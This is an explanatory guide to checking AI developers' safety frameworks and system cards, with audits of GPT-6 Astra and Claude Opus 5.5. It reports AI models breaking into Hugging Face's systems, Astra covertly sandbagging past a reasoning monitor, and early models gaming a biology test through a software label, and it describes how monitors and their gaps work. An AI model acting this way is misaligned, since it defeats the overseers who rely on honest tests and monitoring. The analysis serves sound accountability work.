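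Evidence given under legal compulsion is valuable because lying under oath is a crime, and courts can demand records that a company would not choose to show. Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo became public this way. But witnesses can misremember, they answer only what lawyers ask, and each side picks the documents that help it. An accusation in a lawsuit is not itself evidence. Eight US state attorneys general have accused OpenAI of deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety, but no court has tested their claims, as Neely (2026) notes in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*.

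### How little a company's word proves

An example with invented numbers shows how to work out how much to trust a company that says it did a particular safety test. Suppose 60 of 100 companies did the test. Before hearing from a company, an outsider should think it 60% likely that it did. Of the 60 companies that did the test, 95% say they did, which makes 57. Of the 40 that did not, 70% say they did, which makes 28. So 85 companies say they did the test and 57 of them are telling the truth, which means that hearing a company say it should raise the outsider's estimate from 60% to only about 67%.

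Suppose an outside examiner checks those 85 companies. The check passes 90% of the companies that did the test and 20% of those that did not. On average, about 51 truthful companies and 6 untruthful ones pass, so a company that passes is about 90% likely to have done the test. Most of the increase from 60% comes from the check, which would have raised the estimate to 87% even without the company's statement.

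A statement is weak evidence when companies would make it whether or not it was true. If heavy penalties meant that only 10% of the companies that skipped the test claimed to have run it, the statement alone would raise the estimated probability that a company ran the test from 60% to about 93%. So even people who mainly want to be able to believe true statements have a good reason to support punishing false ones.

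The 90% figure also assumes that the statement and the check are independent given the truth, so that among companies that skipped the test, those that lied about it are no more likely to pass the check than those that did not. This assumption could easily fail if the examiner reads only the company's own report, because a company that lies in public may also lie in its report. If that examiner passed 80% of the companies that lied, the estimate after a pass would be only about 70%, barely more than after the company's statement alone.

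The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, makes a related distinction. A confirmatory assessment examines how a developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions, while a robustness assessment applies independent methods. Confirmation can catch mistakes and exaggerations. But an examiner who starts from the developer's tests is more likely to miss a danger the developer never thought to test for.

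### When silence counts against a company

In the same example, 15 companies say nothing about the test. Only 3 of them did it, so a company's silence should lower the estimated chance that it did the test from 60% to 20%. A statement that it did the test would have changed the estimate much less, because companies that did the test nearly always say so. Missing evidence counts against a claim when the company would probably have provided it if the claim were true.

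Suppose instead that an outsider asks for the exact questions from a biological weapons test. Perhaps 90% of the companies that ran the test would refuse, because the questions could help someone build a weapon. All the companies that did not run it would also refuse, because they have no questions to share. A refusal then lowers the estimated chance that a company ran the test only from 60% to about 57%.

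A company may withhold evidence because publishing it could be dangerous or because it is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes details of the company's computing power and training as commercially sensitive. Neither reason applies to the date of a biological test or the name of the person who approved a release.

Even when a company can't publish evidence, it may be able to show it to an outsider. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic now lets METR publish assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions in areas such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture. Outsiders can also check redactions. METR (2026) read the full version of Anthropic's report on whether its Opus 4.6 model might sabotage its users or developers,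 and assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them.

Vishwarupe and colleagues turn this approach into a rule for research papers. Developers should publish the material behind a safety claim or, if publishing it would be dangerous, show it to confidential reviewers. If they can do neither, they can still make the claim, but they can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. The rule disadvantages an honest company that can't safely show its most hazardous tests to any outsider. Having no such rule would be worse, because any company could then justify a release with evidence that nobody outside could check. Applying the rule doesn't accuse the company of lying, since it only means treating the claim as unsupported.

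Outsiders can learn more from a company's silence if they ask narrow questions with answers that would be harmless to disclose, such as "On what date did you finish the last biological test of this model?" They should keep a record of what they asked and allow reasonable time for a reply, since it proves almost nothing if a company ignores an email sent the night before an article appears. But if a company refuses for weeks to give a date that it has published for its other models, security is unlikely to be the reason.

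## Reading the written policies

A company's safety framework should contain the rules its staff follow, but companies revise these documents often and old copies stay online. Anthropic issued four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2025, then five more between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Someone who quotes a 2025 version today may be describing a duty Anthropic no longer has.

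### Finding the version in force

Anthropic's policy is fairly easy to track because the company lists its versions online with redlines, copies that mark each change. The newest appears to be version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. Meta's current document is version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced in April, and xAI (2026) dated its latest framework 30 June.

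OpenAI's policies are harder to follow because they are spread across several documents. Its newest complete Preparedness Framework is version 2, from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it, but no replacement seems to have appeared by the end of November. Instead, OpenAI announced new rules in posts dated 18 August, 28 September and 18 November. A reader of the framework alone will miss most of what OpenAI now says it requires during training.

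Some companies also keep a second document, written to satisfy the law, whose contents can differ from those of the better-known policy, so it helps to ask which one an executive means by "our framework". OpenAI dropped mass manipulation from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, includes harmful manipulation among its risk tiers. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that this compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

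Other developers may have no framework at all. The evaluator METR proposed such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published ones, none of them from the French developer Mistral or any Chinese company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) names a framework for each of the five American companies above but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a framework.

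Both lists date from 2025, so either company may have published something since. Mistral has signed the EU code of practice and may hold a document that only regulators see in full. These developers mostly publish technical reports on their models, which can include safety tests but don't specify what staff should do about a bad result.

### The five frameworks compared

Entries marked "2025" come from an earlier edition of the policy.

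| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest edition | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Version 2, April 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Version 2, April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Risks covered | Misaligned models, automated AI research, chemical and biological weapons | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Chemical and biological, cyber, loss of control | Malicious use, loss of control (2025) |
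| Thresholds | Set levels for automated research and new weapons, revised in 2026 | "High" and "Critical" | Critical capability levels, plus tracked levels | Specific catastrophic outcomes in each area | Scores on chosen tests (2025) |
| Required safeguards | Regular Risk Reports and dated public goals | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Security levels and a safety case | Hold back high-risk models, stop work on critical ones (2025) | Enough to keep scores within limits (2025) |
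| Internal deployment | Risk Reports cover internal use | Some models; monitoring of all internal tool use since 2026 | Large deployments at the AI-research levels | Limited staff access to high-risk models (2025) | Claims to comply with California's law, which requires a policy on it (2025) |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025) | Chief executive or a delegate; a board committee can halt a release | Internal councils (2025) | A leadership team (2025) | Future of Life Institute found no rule linking thresholds to decisions |
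| Outside review | External reviewers for some Risk Reports | When OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | "Where required or appropriate" | Experts help identify threats (2025) | May show unredacted documents to outside testers (2025) |
| Exceptions and changes | Appendix on competitors; redlines | May adjust after a rival's release, and must say so | Four versions since 2024 | Highest level counted only what a model "uniquely" enabled (2025) | Plans to keep adjusting the framework (2025) |

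Two policies can cover the same risk and require different things. Meta's and xAI's policies both cover loss of control, for example, but a policy on that risk could require a company to test a model for dishonesty, restrict who may use it, or refuse to train it. The rows on safeguards and decisions therefore matter more than the row on risks.

Google DeepMind's policy is unusually specific about internal deployment. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which introduced version 3.0, said the company would extend its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. This covers the danger that a model might speed up or corrupt the building of its successor, but not a small deployment in which a model has access to something important.

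### Who can overrule whom

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the chief executive or someone he appoints, who then decides. Under version 2 of the framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The committee now belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the company's restructuring, says the committee supposedly has an effective right of approval over the business, including the power to halt a model's release.

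On paper, the committee outranks the chief executive, who outranks the advisory group. But the committee can't overrule decisions it doesn't hear about. In the November post, OpenAI said its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. Their powers would be much more useful if a rule required OpenAI to send every determination to the group and every disagreement to the committee.

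Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since its first policy. Under the 2025 edition, this officer and the chief executive decided together whether to release a model, and then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. They could not veto a release, but they had indirect power because they could appoint directors willing to replace the chief executive.

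The board also approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. Readers who want the exact list of sign-offs can start with the section on further changes to governance and review in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026).

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 policy, plans for dealing with a dangerous model went to bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" a compliance council at Google. Outsiders could not tell from this wording whose agreement was necessary or what happened if the councils disagreed. Version 3.1 added a governance section. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, calls that section thin but considers the update an improvement overall. The councils are all inside Google, so its top executives can presumably overrule them.

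Meta's 2025 framework left the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so nobody at Meta can overrule him for long. xAI's policy doesn't link its thresholds to decisions, so it is unclear what decision anyone there would be overruling.

### How Anthropic's pledge to pause disappeared

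The best way to compare two versions of a policy is to start by finding each sentence in the old one that would have forced the company to stop, delay or spend money, and looking for its equivalent in the new one. The reader can then compare what triggers each requirement, which verbs it uses and who decides. It is better to read the company's announcement last, because announcements tend to dwell on additions.

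Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of capability and the protections each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

By 2025 the duty was already softer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of that period required the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed the third level of protection and the company could not provide it immediately. A pause remained as a last resort, but Anthropic would judge whether the interim risk was acceptable.

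Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the unilateral pledge. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to meet alone. Anthropic's own duties mainly concern a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out goals, and regular Risk Reports. An appendix deals with competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

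In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings and wanted more transparency and accountability. It argued that capability tests had been too ambiguous to make a clear public case that models were dangerous, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. Holden Karnofsky has also pointed to the pressure to find no dangerous abilities.

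Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later defended the change as necessary flexibility in a public reply to Calvin. He also described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company shows others how to build AI responsibly. He said a company has much more influence if it is at the frontier. If he is right, a long pause would reduce Anthropic's power to improve the industry.

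Calvin objects that Anthropic abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. This is a serious loss, because the pledge was most valuable in a close race, when every company has a reason to skimp on safety, and the new exception applies in those same conditions. The "race to the top" argument is also hard to test, because it can justify continuing development at almost any level of risk.

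But the new documents give outsiders more to examine. In February 2026, Anthropic set a Roadmap goal of building an internal method for breaking its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The method had to match or beat all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic said it had "moderate confidence" of meeting the deadline of 1 January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal on 6 October.

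Outsiders can check that date against the deadline and ask for the comparison behind it. The weak point is that Anthropic itself chose the goal, did the comparison and declared the goal met. It can also change a goal, although it archives the old text.

In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary. Since version 3.0 of the policy, readers can no longer safely assume that a pause will follow, as someone who remembers the 2023 text might.

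### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It graded each risk from "low" to "critical", and OpenAI committed not to release a model that scored above "medium" with safeguards in place. Version 2 dropped the lower grades and allows OpenAI to release a model with "High" capabilities if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

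The old "medium" limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, whereas the new "high" grade describes what the model can do before them, so the two are not levels on the same scale. A model with a dangerous ability and excellent safeguards could pass under either rule. But OpenAI now has to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, instead of giving the remaining risk a grade that outsiders could compare with a fixed limit.

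OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised a sharper focus on specific risks, stronger requirements for minimising them, and clearer guidance on how to evaluate, govern and disclose them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Both descriptions were accurate, so it is unwise to rely on either alone. Experts were split, and several praised OpenAI for publishing the document voluntarily.

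OpenAI attached four conditions to the exception for rivals, more than most retellings suggest. It said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, check that overall risk would not rise, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Public acknowledgement is the most useful condition because outsiders would know that OpenAI had used the exception and could examine its reasons.

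### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 7 August, it had concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out new rules on 18 August.

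OpenAI's monitoring changed the most. It had focused on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered all training and inference (running a trained model) that involved tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools in models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. For Astra, it also requires monitoring for all inference with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of one) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity.

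The company also required stronger isolation for untrusted code and its strictest security for all work involving Astra or cyber models. It designed the network controls so that a single breach alone should not give a model unauthorised internet access.

These rules are more specific than most of the framework, but OpenAI published them in a post and gave no date for when it "will evolve" the framework to include them. OpenAI can change rules announced this way by writing another post, with no version number or redline to alert readers.

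### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI went further and said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's procedure. The safety case must cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the training run.

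The dissent report is a sensible addition because people who want to continue a run will find reasons why it is safe. The individual vetoes also make it more likely that a fatal flaw will stop the run. Suppose three reviewers each have an even chance of noticing the flaw. If stopping the run takes a majority, the chance of stopping it is 50%. If one veto is enough, the chance rises to 87.5%, because the run continues only when all three miss the flaw. Real reviewers read the same document and talk to each other, so the improvement would be smaller. An outsider would also want to know whether the chief executive can override a veto.

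Once training is under way, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI should begin a plan for pausing every affected run. The Safety and Security Committee should have access to the safety case, and auditors should see enough to verify it. OpenAI also wants to keep tamper-proof records of what its AI agents did, which would help investigators after an incident.

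The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They also leave out pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Zvi, who had criticised OpenAI's earlier conduct, wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he didn't know whether the plan would be enough, but that fully implementing it would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice.

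The use of "should" is still a problem. OpenAI described these guidelines as initial and said it was working on a framework to codify them. Until that framework appears, outsiders have no fixed text to judge a particular run against.

### Spotting clauses that require nothing

Readers can test whether a clause is empty by trying to write the headline that a reporter with full access to the company could publish if the company broke it. If no such headline is possible, the clause requires nothing.

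xAI (2025), in its August framework, described thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage the safety of its models. No headline could show a breach, because xAI would be keeping its word whether it used them or not. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page includes a commitment to involve external parties "where required or appropriate". "Required" adds nothing to the duties that already exist, and "appropriate" leaves the choice to Google. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause about outside evaluation, which it promises only if it thinks a deployment warrants more testing and "when available and feasible".

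Comparisons can also be too vague to check. OpenAI said in August that it now requires "stronger evidence" of aligned behaviour during training. To report a breach, the journalist would need to know how strong the evidence was before and how much stronger it has to be now.

Undefined thresholds cause more trouble because they can look like firm rules until someone tries to apply them. In February 2026, safety experts said OpenAI had failed to apply the misalignment safeguards that its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach "High" for cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which it said the model had not shown.

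The framework set no threshold for long-range autonomy, so neither side could settle the matter by citing a number of hours. OpenAI could have avoided this ambiguity by defining the term in 2025. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) noted that the models in the Hugging Face attack reportedly operated independently for days, which seems long enough to qualify.

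Exceptions that let a company relax its rules because of what a competitor has done are harder to judge, because some of them are reasonable. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, a company that withholds it may reduce the danger very little. But these exceptions can also let companies take turns relaxing their rules. Company A releases a risky model, and Company B follows because its own release adds little to the danger A has created. A then justifies its next release by pointing to B's. Each release can pass a test of added risk while the total risk keeps rising. To prevent this, the companies could measure added risk from the level on a fixed date, or agree on a level of danger at which no exception applies.

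A definition can also hide such an exception. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. A model that gave the same help as a rival's might not reach that level, even though the policy had no clause about rivals.

OpenAI has proposed a way to reduce the need for these exceptions. According to the news outlet RBC-Ukraine, it called for capability thresholds shared by all developers. Each developer would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate before crossing the next threshold, so that cautious companies don't suffer commercially.

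A clause can pass the headline test and still be weak, so readers also have to decide whether keeping it would make anyone safer. One of xAI's 2025 criteria for deployment was that its model should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. That criterion is clear, and a reporter could easily show a breach, but a model that lied in 45% of cases would meet it.

Most clauses that commit a company to nothing are easy to fix. For example, "We will involve external experts where appropriate" could become "Before release, an outside tester will examine every model that reaches a critical level. If this is impossible, we will publish the reason within 30 days." The company could still make exceptions, but it would have to explain them publicly.

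### The case for flexible wording

A company can have a good reason to keep its policy vague, because nobody knows which tests will be informative for a model that doesn't exist yet. If the policy specified a particular test score, the company could find a year later that every model passes, or that its engineers had trained for the test. Following the policy strictly would then waste the time of people who could be investigating a more serious danger.

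New dangers also appear faster than companies can write rules for them. OpenAI introduced its August requirements within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. If every change had needed months of formal revision, the company might have kept training under rules it knew were inadequate. In its 2026 framework, xAI allows for new dangers by saying it "may" assess risks other than the listed ones. This "may" differs from the one in its 2025 text because it adds to the company's options without weakening a listed duty.

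Anthropic's conduct provides some evidence for Amodei's side. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in late November he announced a delay in training the company's next frontier model, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted it. So a company without a binding pledge to pause can still choose to wait. But the delay also shows the limits of relying on discretion, because management could have decided against the extra six weeks.

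Discretion is easier to accept when the company has to name the person who used it, record the reason and tell someone outside the company. It is hardest to accept when the company is deciding whether to continue despite a known danger, where the financial pressure is strongest. Amodei himself now wants a regulator to have the power to block training, internal deployment or release when the risk is unacceptable.

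## Checking whether the policy was followed for a particular model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets requirements for such models. To check whether the company met them, an outsider can look for evidence of each one in what OpenAI published about Astra. This only tests whether a company followed its own policy, so a company with a weak policy can pass easily.

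### The steps

1. Find the version of the policy in force on the model's release date, and save a copy.
2. List what that version required the company to do for a model of this kind.
3. Find the system card or risk report, and note when the company published and edited it.
4. Match each requirement to a test result, decision or date that would show the company met it.
5. Check that the model the testers examined is the one customers received.
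6. Note which requirements have no evidence beside them.
7. Ask the company about those gaps, and keep the reply.

A company's website can mislead readers about which rules apply. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to policy pages, detected on 19 August that OpenAI had reorganised its safety page to feature newer posts in place of the April 2025 framework. The framework still applied, so a visitor who read only the featured posts would have missed most of the rules. Trackers can also raise false alarms, as when ConductAtlas flagged the page for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework on 11 August, though OpenAI had only swapped a link to a featured article.

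System cards can also change after publication. OpenAI edited the Astra card three times in its first month. On 9 September it added caveats to the alignment results and removed a chart it thought was confusing. On 22 September it corrected health scores from a misconfigured test, and on 29 September it added an appendix on a new product. Anyone quoting the card should give the date of their copy.

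An edit can also change what a company seems to have promised. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 at first described a commitment covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. On 10 February Anthropic corrected this to "all future frontier models", the wording it had used when it made the commitment. A critic who had only the first version would have held Anthropic to a broader promise than it had made.

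### What the framework required for Astra

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework was the newest complete edition when OpenAI released Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines "Critical" the same way that edition does. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal.

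In the framework, OpenAI commits to stop developing a model at this level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Safeguards must also "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development and before release. By severe harm, OpenAI means an outcome that kills or badly injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

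### Did OpenAI halt development?

Whether the company followed its policy for a particular model is the hardest requirement to check, and the most important. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face attack. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted a large training run that it had paused for longer, and on 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating.

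OpenAI stopped only part of Astra's development. On 18 August it said that some Astra training and evaluations already met the new security requirements it had "defined and started implementing" over the preceding weeks, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The framework requires a halt only until the company has *specified* a Critical standard, and does not require it to publish the standard. If OpenAI's new requirements were that standard, and it wrote them down before Astra's training continued, it kept its commitment. It could also argue that until 1 September it only suspected Astra was Critical.

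The case against OpenAI is that "halt further development" ordinarily means stopping all development, and that outsiders can't tell when OpenAI specified the standard. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already complained that OpenAI hadn't worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. The public record is consistent with both accounts, and knowing when OpenAI specified the standard would help a lot in deciding between them.

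### Matching the ratings to the tests

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyber capabilities, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement. Outsiders can compare each rating with the test results in the card.

The cyber rating looks cautious. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a hardened browser to attack and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra had a working exploit after 29 hours, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra then adapted the exploit to the public version in another 12 hours. The outside testing firm Irregular found weaker capabilities. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, against 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used these results to argue for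 a lower rating, which would have saved it a lot of money.

OpenAI says that Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of four biology tests for the High level. This is correct only if refusals count as successes. Astra scored 63% on a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% threshold, but OpenAI's adjustment for refusals raises this to 90%. The adjustment is sensible because a model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it correctly. A reader who saw only the raw scores would count two passes and might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had overstated the number.

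The tests for the Critical level in biology are newer and harder to judge. OpenAI retired two old tests and added three, leaving four, and Astra fell short of the threshold on all four. On one of the new tests, in which a model predicts how mutations change a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI chose that threshold after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls the approach preliminary. To rule out that OpenAI already knew Astra's score when it chose the threshold, an outsider would need a record showing that the threshold came first.

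OpenAI had good reason to replace at least one of the old tests. That test was supposed to hide how many of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, but some unfinished versions of the model worked out the number from a label in the test software that contained "single_true".

The self-improvement rating is based partly on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, below the threshold for High. Outsiders can't repeat this test because the bugs are internal. A High rating here would have added no requirements, because it calls only for High-standard security controls, which Astra's cyber abilities already required.

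All these ratings are reliable only if Astra was trying to do well on the tests. When OpenAI told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance.

The framework's suggested response to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is to test in a way that overcomes it or to assume a conservative upper limit on the model's ability. Counting refusals as successes gives an upper limit if the model refuses openly, but not if it deliberately gives wrong answers. However, OpenAI defines the problem as having both the ability and the tendency to sandbag. The experiment demonstrated the ability in a model told to underperform, so it is unclear whether the framework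 required anything more.

### Was the tested model the released one?

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested pre-release versions of Astra, including one that would answer requests the public version refuses. OpenAI describes these versions by type but doesn't give build numbers or dates, so a reader can't tell how much the model changed between SecureBio's tests and the launch.

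Customers also don't all get the same protection. OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised actions in ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its newer programming interface, but not in an older interface where the model cannot reason and use tools together. In the newer interface, the monitor cannot automatically pause some requests because it cannot link them into one conversation. OpenAI warns that the monitor runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

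The same question applies to new products. The appendix of 29 September covers "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works continuously has more chances to do something unauthorised than a chatbot that runs only when prompted, so readers should look for tests of the agents themselves.

### Results for Astra

| What the framework called for | Public evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
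| Rate Astra against the thresholds | Ratings and test scores in the card | Outsiders can confirm |
| Halt development until a Critical standard exists | Partial pauses, but no date for the standard | Outsiders cannot tell |
| Protect the model during development | OpenAI's account of encryption, isolation and monitoring | Company's word |
| Sufficiently reduce the risk before release | Test results, some from outsiders; OpenAI judged them sufficient | Company's word |
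| Report on safeguards against misalignment | A public summary of an internal Safeguards Report | Company's word |
| Allow for sandbagging | An adjustment for refusals; evidence that Astra can sandbag covertly | Outsiders cannot tell |
| Get the Safety Advisory Group's advice and leadership's decision | OpenAI's statement that both happened | Company's word |
| Give the board's safety committee oversight | Records that stay inside OpenAI | Outsiders cannot tell |

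Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI met one of the eight items, and none of the evidence shows a clear breach. OpenAI could have met all eight, so "one out of eight" is a count of what the public can confirm and shouldn't be reported as the company's adherence score.

The evidence classed as "company's word" also varies widely in quality. OpenAI gives a lot of detail about its safeguards against misuse. It says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says four private firms looked for jailbreaks and found none that met its criteria for a serious one, although its own searches found some that it had to fix. By contrast, OpenAI reports the advisory group's recommendation in a single sentence, without giving a date or saying whether anyone disagreed.

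Outsiders could ask OpenAI about these gaps. When did it specify the Critical standard, and what Astra training continued between 6 August and that date? When did the Safety Advisory Group make its recommendation? Did the model's training continue after the outside tests? OpenAI could answer all of these questions without helping an attacker.

### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, when version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy was in force. That policy relies on Risk Reports that cover several models, so a reader has to check the model's system card together with the latest Risk Report and compare their dates.

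The August 2026 Risk Report came out before Opus 5.5. METR's November review doesn't cover the model either, unless Anthropic was already using it internally by METR's cut-off date of 15 July.

Anthropic sometimes assesses a model by comparing it with another. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, says that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic also found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. OpenAI likewise relied on a comparison for GPT-6 Luna, a small model related to Astra. It skipped the tests for the Critical level in biology because Luna had done worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for the High level.

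Relying on an older model's assessment is an efficient way to assess a weaker model, but an error in that assessment carries over to every model that depends on it. For Opus 5.5, a reader needs to know which model Anthropic used for comparison, when it tested that model, and whether Opus 5.5 is no more capable. Public benchmarks can help answer the last question. If Opus 5.5 is more capable than the older model, Anthropic needs new evidence.

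Readers also need to know which configuration a result describes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one underlying model in two forms. Fable has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so a test of Mythos may show what the model can do, but it is little evidence of what Fable would do for a member of the public.

| Question about Opus 5.5 | Public evidence | Result |
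|---|---|---|
| Which policy applied? | Anthropic's dated list of versions | Outsiders can confirm |
| Was there a recent Risk Report? | The report of August 2026 | Outsiders can confirm, but it predates the release |
| Did METR's November review cover the model? | METR's cut-off date of 15 July | Not unless Anthropic was already using it |
| Do findings about earlier models still apply? | Anthropic's comparisons, plus public benchmarks | Partly the company's word |
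| Did the right people approve the release? | Internal records | Company's word |

Outsiders could also ask whether the company reviewed the model before using it internally. In February 2026, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the alignment of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before letting its staff use it, which it had not done for earlier models. Anthropic could easily disclose the date of an equivalent review for Opus 5.5.

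Zvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release that model, but that its process was breaking down and was not on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5. If he is right, a good decision about one model is only weak evidence that the next decision will be good.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment safeguards that its framework required. It argued that OpenAI had therefore broken California's new law on frontier AI. OpenAI denied any breach, saying the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy.

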